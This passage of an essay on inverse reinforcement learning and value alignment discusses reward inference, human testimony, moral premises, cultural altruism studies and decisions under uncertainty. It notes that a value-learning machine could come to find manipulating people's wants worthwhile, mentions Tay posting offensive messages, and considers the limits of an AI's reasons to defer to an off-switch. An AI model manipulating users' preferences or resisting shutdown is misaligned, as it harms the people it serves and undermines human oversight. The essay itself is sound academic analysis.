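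Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the decision process as well. If the poker player were a computer program, we could read its code and see whether it called because it expected to win or because it expected to lose. But we would have to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represented that chance. Brains have no such labels, so interpreting them would be even harder.

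### Assuming what counts as a mistake

Every response so far has relied on a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues treat giving in to temptation as a departure from what a person prefers. Shah and colleagues assume either that people plan fairly well or that what they want is already known for some tasks. Kim and colleagues limit how large each demonstrator's shortfall can be. If a chess player who is good at winning were actually trying to lose, their shortfall would be very large, so a low enough limit rules out that explanation.

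Some of these assumptions are hardly controversial. For example, assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want is enough to reject the idea that most chess players are trying to lose. But it isn't enough to settle subtler cases. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an advertiser who shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from the sales that they really like the product. The adverts may have changed what people want, or they may have made people act against what they want. Both explanations predict the same sales, and people can be fairly good at getting what they want under either.

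The choice between these explanations affects what a machine should do. If people's wants really change to match whatever they can be persuaded to buy, a machine could serve them by persuading them to want something very easy to supply. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small probability that this explanation is right could make manipulation look worthwhile. An assumption about mistakes therefore has to cover the machine's own influence on people.

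### What people say about their own mistakes

People write a lot about their mistakes. Chess players annotate their lost games and mark the moves they regret. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day while wishing they could stop, and many such people have written about it. Text can also reveal beliefs and long-term plans that behaviour doesn't show. A diarist may mention that they thought the café was open, or that the boring work was for an exam in June.

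But writing is behaviour too, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose the chess player loses and then says, "I wanted to win." Three explanations fit this remark equally well. He may be an ordinary player who wants to win and to be understood. He may want to lose and to mislead people, but have a planner that defeats both aims. Or he may act without regard to any reward and simply say these words after losing. Adding every letter and diary he ever wrote to the evidence would not help us choose between the three.

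Trusting what he said breaks the tie. Suppose a program starts with even odds that he wanted to win or lose, and assumes that people describe their wants truthfully 90% of the time. His saying that he wanted to win then makes the odds nine to one that he did. If the program assumed 10% instead, the same remark would make the odds nine to one that he wanted to lose. The program could measure how often people tell the truth about things it can check, such as train times and football scores, and apply that figure to what they say about their wants. This is reasonable, but it is still an assumption, because nobody can check what people want.

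This is a good assumption because it is much simpler than a complete theory of human bias, yet provides information about a huge number of particular mistakes. People already rely on it whenever they believe a friend who says "I didn't mean to do that". Text may therefore help more with learning the planner than with learning the reward function, since records of behaviour almost never show which actions were mistakes.

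A video of the chess game might show that the player never looked at the corner where his opponent's bishop stood, which suggests that he overlooked the bishop. His face may fall when he notices it. The program again has to assume that people usually look at what they are thinking about, and that a fallen face means disappointment.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that using film can also introduce an assumption before any inference starts. If somebody attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow shows anything about his values. A program that labels the blow as an action and then looks for the reward behind it assumes that it does. They also warn that short clips of people don't reveal their long-term plans. For example, a single clip of somebody doing a boring task can't show whether it is day 12 of a 100-day plan.

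People's accounts of themselves are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite surveys in which changing only the order of the questions changed the values people reported. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle about risk was rational after researchers argued for one of the answers. People also tend to overlook their own biases. One comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

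A program that relies on people's testimony therefore needs a way to choose between conflicting statements. For example, a smoker may write on Monday that every cigarette is a mistake, and on Friday that he was wrong to quit. If he is equally sincere on both days, assuming that people are honest isn't enough to determine whether the program should treat his smoking or his quitting as the mistake.

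## From an inferred reward to human values

Even if a program gets past all these problems and infers an accurate reward function for the smoker and for everyone else in the record, those functions only describe what each person wants. They may not be enough to determine what a machine should do, because people sometimes want things that nobody should help them get, and they often want things that conflict.

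### What people do and what they ought to do

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) warns that learning values by observation invites the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to happen from what does happen. Few people always tell the truth, but it doesn't follow that lying is ethical. An argument for a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) separates two meanings of "value", what people see as desirable and what is ethically right, and argues that observation alone can't establish the second.

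An inferred reward function is a fact about a person, such as that she will walk two extra steps to avoid a rug. That fact implies nothing about what a robot should do unless the designer adds a premise that isn't in the data, for example that robots should do what their owners want. Russell adds one openly when he makes it the machine's purpose to realise human values.

Kim and colleagues object to a similar premise, that machines ought to have our values. They argue that most people cheat a little, so machines with our values would cheat too, and that people don't want all the values they observe in one another, because they know some are bad. These are good reasons not to build a machine that copies people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay copied people and began posting offensive messages after Twitter users sent it racist and misogynistic ones.

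Russell's machine is different because it satisfies people's preferences without adopting them, like the robot that fetches coffee without wanting any. If a woman cheats at cards, the machine has no reason to cheat for itself, but it does have a reason to help her cheat. This reply therefore doesn't settle which preferences the machine should help satisfy.

Kim and colleagues want to combine observation with principles that don't come from observation, an approach they develop further in *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021). One of these principles is a test of a person's reasons. Suppose somebody steals a watch because she wants it and can get away with it. Her plan is ethical only if this statement is true:

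$$\Diamond_a P\Big(C_1(a)\wedge C_2(a)\wedge A(a)\wedge \forall x\,\big(C_1(x)\wedge C_2(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\Big)$$

C₁(a) means that person a wants an item on display, C₂(a) that she can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that she steals it. The arrow means that person x takes those reasons as justifying the theft. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The thief would have to believe that she could still get away with it if everybody with the same reasons stole. She can't rationally believe this, because shops would install better security, so the plan fails.

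Observation can still help here, since how shops would respond is a question of fact. But the test requires the thief's reasons, and a film of the theft doesn't contain them. Its result also depends on how she describes them. "I want this watch and the guard is asleep" might pass, because few people would ever be in that position. Kim and colleagues rightly require the most general reasons that she thinks justify the act, but a program would have to infer those too.

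In practice, designers often supply the moral premise by choosing whose behaviour the machine learns from. Kim and colleagues describe a robot wheelchair that learned from considerate pedestrians to keep to the right. They suggest that the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people if it had been trained on a crowded New York pavement.

### Cruel preferences

Russell accepts that some people are evil and that a robot must filter out values incompatible with the general welfare. He would like to do this without imposing a list of permitted values in advance, because any such list would reflect one culture. His tentative suggestion, which borrows from Immanuel Kant, is that a reward function that gives little or negative weight to other people's well-being is not self-consistent, because if everyone had it, nobody would get much reward.

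A small example supports him. Suppose each person can help one other person, which loses the helper 1 and gains the other person 3. If nobody cares about anyone else, nobody helps and everyone ends up with 0. If everyone values other people's gains half as much as their own, helping is worth −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 to the helper, so everyone helps and each person ends up with 2.

If people can make binding agreements, two entirely selfish people would agree to help each other and would also end up 2 better off. Their reward functions have not changed, so whether selfishness passes the test depends on the surrounding institutions.

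Prejudice is harder to detect with this test. Suppose everyone in a town of 100 people has a reward function that gives weight to the well-being of 95 residents and none to that of the other five. The 95 help one another and gain 2 each, while nobody helps the five. The average gain is 1.9, compared with 2 if everyone helped everyone, so this reward function passes easily. But a harmless wish to win a chess tournament fails, because only one entrant can win, however many want to.

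A simpler defence against cruelty is for the machine to count the victim's reward as well. If a pickpocket would gain 1 and his victim would lose 3, a machine that serves both of them won't help with the theft. This deals with most ordinary crime, but not with ten bullies who each gain 1 from tormenting somebody who loses 5. To protect that victim, a designer has to decide that some pleasures don't count, which is a moral premise, as is Russell's demand for self-consistency.

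### Learning a group's altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used IRL to learn how much two groups of people cared about somebody else. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to make onion soups and earned 10 points per soup. The onions were close to the player's stove but far from the stove of a second cook, who kept asking for help. The player could leave onions for this cook on a bridge between the kitchens, but doing so took time away from making soup. The players didn't know that the second cook was a program.

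In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players gave 0.14. The researchers took 2,958 recordings of players carrying an onion, 476 of which ended at the bridge, and trained a maximum-entropy model on each group's recordings. Each model used a small neural network and described each moment with 18 numbers. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino model and 0.08 in the White one.

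Oliveira and colleagues tested whether these rewards carried over to other situations. In six new kitchen layouts, the Latino model always put more weight on sharing, relative to cooking, than the White model did. They also wrote a different game, in which an agent with a good salary decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. They matched the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". The agent with the Latino reward function donated more often.

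This last result is close to guaranteed, because an agent that values the other player's money at 0.27 will usually give more than one that values it at 0.08. It would be more informative to test whether Latino and White people differ in the same way when they play the donation game themselves. Oliveira and colleagues recommend this experiment, but nobody has done it. They also cite a finding that Maasai men play a trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

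The reported averages and spreads also imply that a player's group accounts for only about 4% of the variation between players, so knowing someone's group reveals little about them as an individual. Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning also influenced how players behaved. Because the White group was 78% women and the Latino group 52%, the true cultural difference could be larger or smaller than it looks.

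Players' generosity also changed within minutes. In the second round, they worked in the awkward kitchen, and a program in the other kitchen gave onions to half of them. Those who received help roughly doubled their sharing in the third round, and by then the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. A reward function learned from the first round was out of date by the third. Sharing also didn't reduce players' pay, since the researchers paid everyone $2 whatever their score.

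The study also does something Russell warns against. In the donation game, the program gets a reward of 1 for having money *itself*, because the players valued onions in their own pots. It is like Russell's example of the robot that learns to want coffee. A machine that served its owner would use the 0.27 to judge how much the owner would like to give away, and would get no reward for having anything itself.

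Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, says in a University of Washington news release (2025) that he expects the method to scale with more varied data, so that a company could tune a model to a culture before releasing it there. According to the release, more cultural groups and competing values still need testing. Oliveira and colleagues warn that such a system could also learn a group's prejudices, and suggest filtering what it learns and does, though someone not represented in the data would have to write the filter.

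### Weighing people against one another

Even without prejudice, a machine that serves several people has to compare the strength of their wishes. IRL doesn't provide a common scale for this, because a person's choices don't determine the size of their rewards unless β is known. The lack of a scale hardly matters when the machine has one owner, but when two owners disagree, the choice of scale can determine whose wishes it follows.

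Suppose Ana chooses to open the window on 88% of evenings when she is alone, and Ben chooses to close it on 95%. If β is 1 for both, Ana prefers it open by 2 and Ben prefers it closed by 3, so a robot that adds up their rewards should close it. But if Ben just chooses more consistently, with a β of 2, his preference is only 1.5 and the robot should open it. Both explanations predict the same choices, so observing more evenings can't show which is right.

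The designer can avoid the comparison by giving everyone's reward function the same range, or by using only people's rankings of the options. Kim and colleagues discuss a system that used rankings to combine answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should save. It gave each option points according to its place in each person's ranking and chose the one with the most points. They object that the winner of a vote isn't always right. In 1838, Pennsylvania's legislators voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

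They prefer methods that combine total benefit with fairness to whoever is worst off. If one plan gives three people 9, 9 and 0 and another gives them 5 each, the first has the larger total but the second is better for the worst-off person. IRL can estimate all six numbers, but it gives no reason to choose one plan over the other. Russell says that robots must mediate between conflicting preferences, and calls this a problem for social scientists as well as engineers.

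The written and filmed record also gives some people more weight than others before anyone chooses a rule. A woman who published forty novels left far more evidence than her cook. Kim and colleagues mention Amazon's attempt to build a program to pick out promising job applicants. The company stopped the project in 2018 because most of its data came from men and the program favoured men. Even the Moral Machine's 30 million responses, from more than 180 countries, came only from people who could get online and chose to take part.

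A designer can correct some of this by giving each person equal weight. If city-dwellers left nine times as many records per head as villagers, each village record can count nine times. But the designer has to know which groups matter, and reweighting can't account for people who left no records.

### Values with names and weights

Some researchers try to make disagreements easier to see by learning a separate reward function for each value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people agree on what each value means but differ in how much they care about it. Agent j's reward is then a weighted sum:

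$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_i w_{j,i}\, R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

Here R with the subscript vᵢ scores a step by value i alone, and w is the weight that agent j gives to that value. In the paper's example, a short route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight gets −5.6 from the city route and −5.4 from the motorway, so she takes the motorway, although it is slower and she cares more about speed than sustainability.

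Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested a method in two simulations. It first learns the score for each value from comparisons of trajectories, then uses maximum-entropy IRL to find the weights that explain an agent's behaviour.

In Firefighters, which has 1,200 possible states, an agent deals with a fire in a tall building. Its two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, such as having the right equipment before trying to contain a fire, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. For six agents with different priorities, the program recovered the weight each gave to each value to within 0.002. The learned reward functions ordered 99.2% to 99.6% of randomly chosen pairs of trajectories correctly.

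Roadworld uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The program reproduced the routes of all ten agents and ordered 95.0% to 99.8% of the pairs correctly, but it got some of the weights badly wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inferred weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

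Faster roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who only wants to save time looks much like one who also cares about the environment. The error would matter if the faster route used more fuel. Suppose one route scores −10 for time and −30 for fuel, another scores −13 and −10, and they are equally comfortable. The driver would take the first, because they don't care about fuel. A program using the inferred weights would choose the second.

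The method achieved its near-perfect scores under very favourable conditions. All the agents were simulated, and the comparisons included the exact strength of each preference, calculated from the true scores. To find the weights, the program used each agent's full policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. The test shows that the method can recover numbers that the researchers put in, which is a necessary first step. It does not show that firefighters or drivers have such numbers.

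The method also depends on moral assumptions made in advance. Somebody has to list the values before learning starts, and no agent can have a negative weight, so a person who enjoys other people's suffering can at worst appear indifferent to it. The method also assumes that people agree on what each value means, which is doubtful. Fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that a single definition may not suit a multicultural society.

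### Whether values are reward functions

A more basic objection is that no list of weights could represent what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that some values can't be measured on a single scale.

Someone choosing between careers as a nurse and a musician may think that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal in value to her, a slightly higher salary for nurses would make her prefer nursing. But many people would prefer better-paid nursing to nursing at the original salary and still not prefer it to music. No single reward function fits all three judgements. A Boltzmann model would treat these people's hesitation as near-indifference, and a robot might then choose a career for them as if the choice hardly mattered.

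A *set* of reward functions can represent her position. Suppose nursing scores 5 for care and 1 for creativity, music scores 1 and 5, and the higher salary adds half a point to nursing whatever the weights. If she accepts any weight on care from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on creativity, better-paid nursing beats lower-paid nursing under every accepted weight but beats music under only some. The machine can then treat the choice between better-paid nursing and music as hers to make. Using a set answers the objection about a single scale, but it gives up the single best plan that reinforcement learning normally looks for.

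The missing meaning is harder to restore. A man may visit his aunt in hospital out of love, duty or the hope of an inheritance, and a film of the visit looks the same in each case. A designer could add the man's motives to the description of the state, and the reward function could then assign these visits different rewards. With enough added detail, a reward function can represent almost any rule of conduct. But it may then just restate the rule, like the explanation that a chess player wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and it won't help a machine in cases the rule doesn't cover.

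Zhi-Xuan and others propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people affected. A medical assistant, for instance, would act as a good medical assistant should, even if a patient wanted something else. The written record could still help a system learn these standards, since it contains many complaints about bad doctors. The proposal fits much of ordinary morality better than maximising a reward does, but somebody has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if the participants can't agree.

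### Acting while still unsure

A machine will often have to act before anybody has settled these questions. If it will never learn any more about the reward, the mathematics is simple. Russell points out that the best policy for an uncertain reward function is the same as the best policy for its average, because the expected return of a policy π is

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t\, \bar{R}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

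where R̄ is the average reward function. The machine can replace its uncertainty with R̄ and plan as though it were certain.

If a robot can learn more, it may do better by asking or waiting. Suppose it is clearing an attic and finds a box of old letters. There is a 98% chance that the owner thinks they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 2, and a 2% chance that she treasures them, in which case it is worth −50. Interrupting her to ask reduces the total by 0.5, and storing the box until she is free reduces it by 0.3.

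| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leaves the box in the attic for good | 0 |
| Throws the letters out now | 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 50 = 0.96 |
| Interrupts her to ask | 0.98 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.46 |
| Stores the box and asks later | 0.98 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.66 |

Acting on the average is better than doing nothing, but storing the box is better than either because it keeps both options open. A truthful answer from the owner is worth 1 here, because it raises the average from 0.96 to 1.96. If the burden of being asked outweighed that gain, the robot should throw the letters out without asking, although it would then destroy treasured letters in about one such case in fifty.

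The average also depends on the scale of each reward function. If the program gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a reward function under which losing the letters is worth −10,000, that function alone contributes −10 to the average and outweighs everything else. The designer's choice of scale can therefore determine what the robot does.

Asking helps only if the answer can distinguish between the possibilities. The owner can say whether she wants the letters, but the smoker's answer depends on the day, and Ana and Ben will each answer clearly without settling their dispute. Russell's off-switch argument has the same limit. The owner's decision to press the switch shows what she wants, but not whether her wishes should outweigh her neighbour's, so uncertainty about whose wishes should prevail gives the robot no reason to defer to her.

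Waiting can also be risky. A robot firefighter that hasn't learned how to weigh professional practice against the chance of saving one more person can't put off the decision while the building burns. It has to act on an average over the possible weights, so it's better to ask firefighters and residents about them before a fire.
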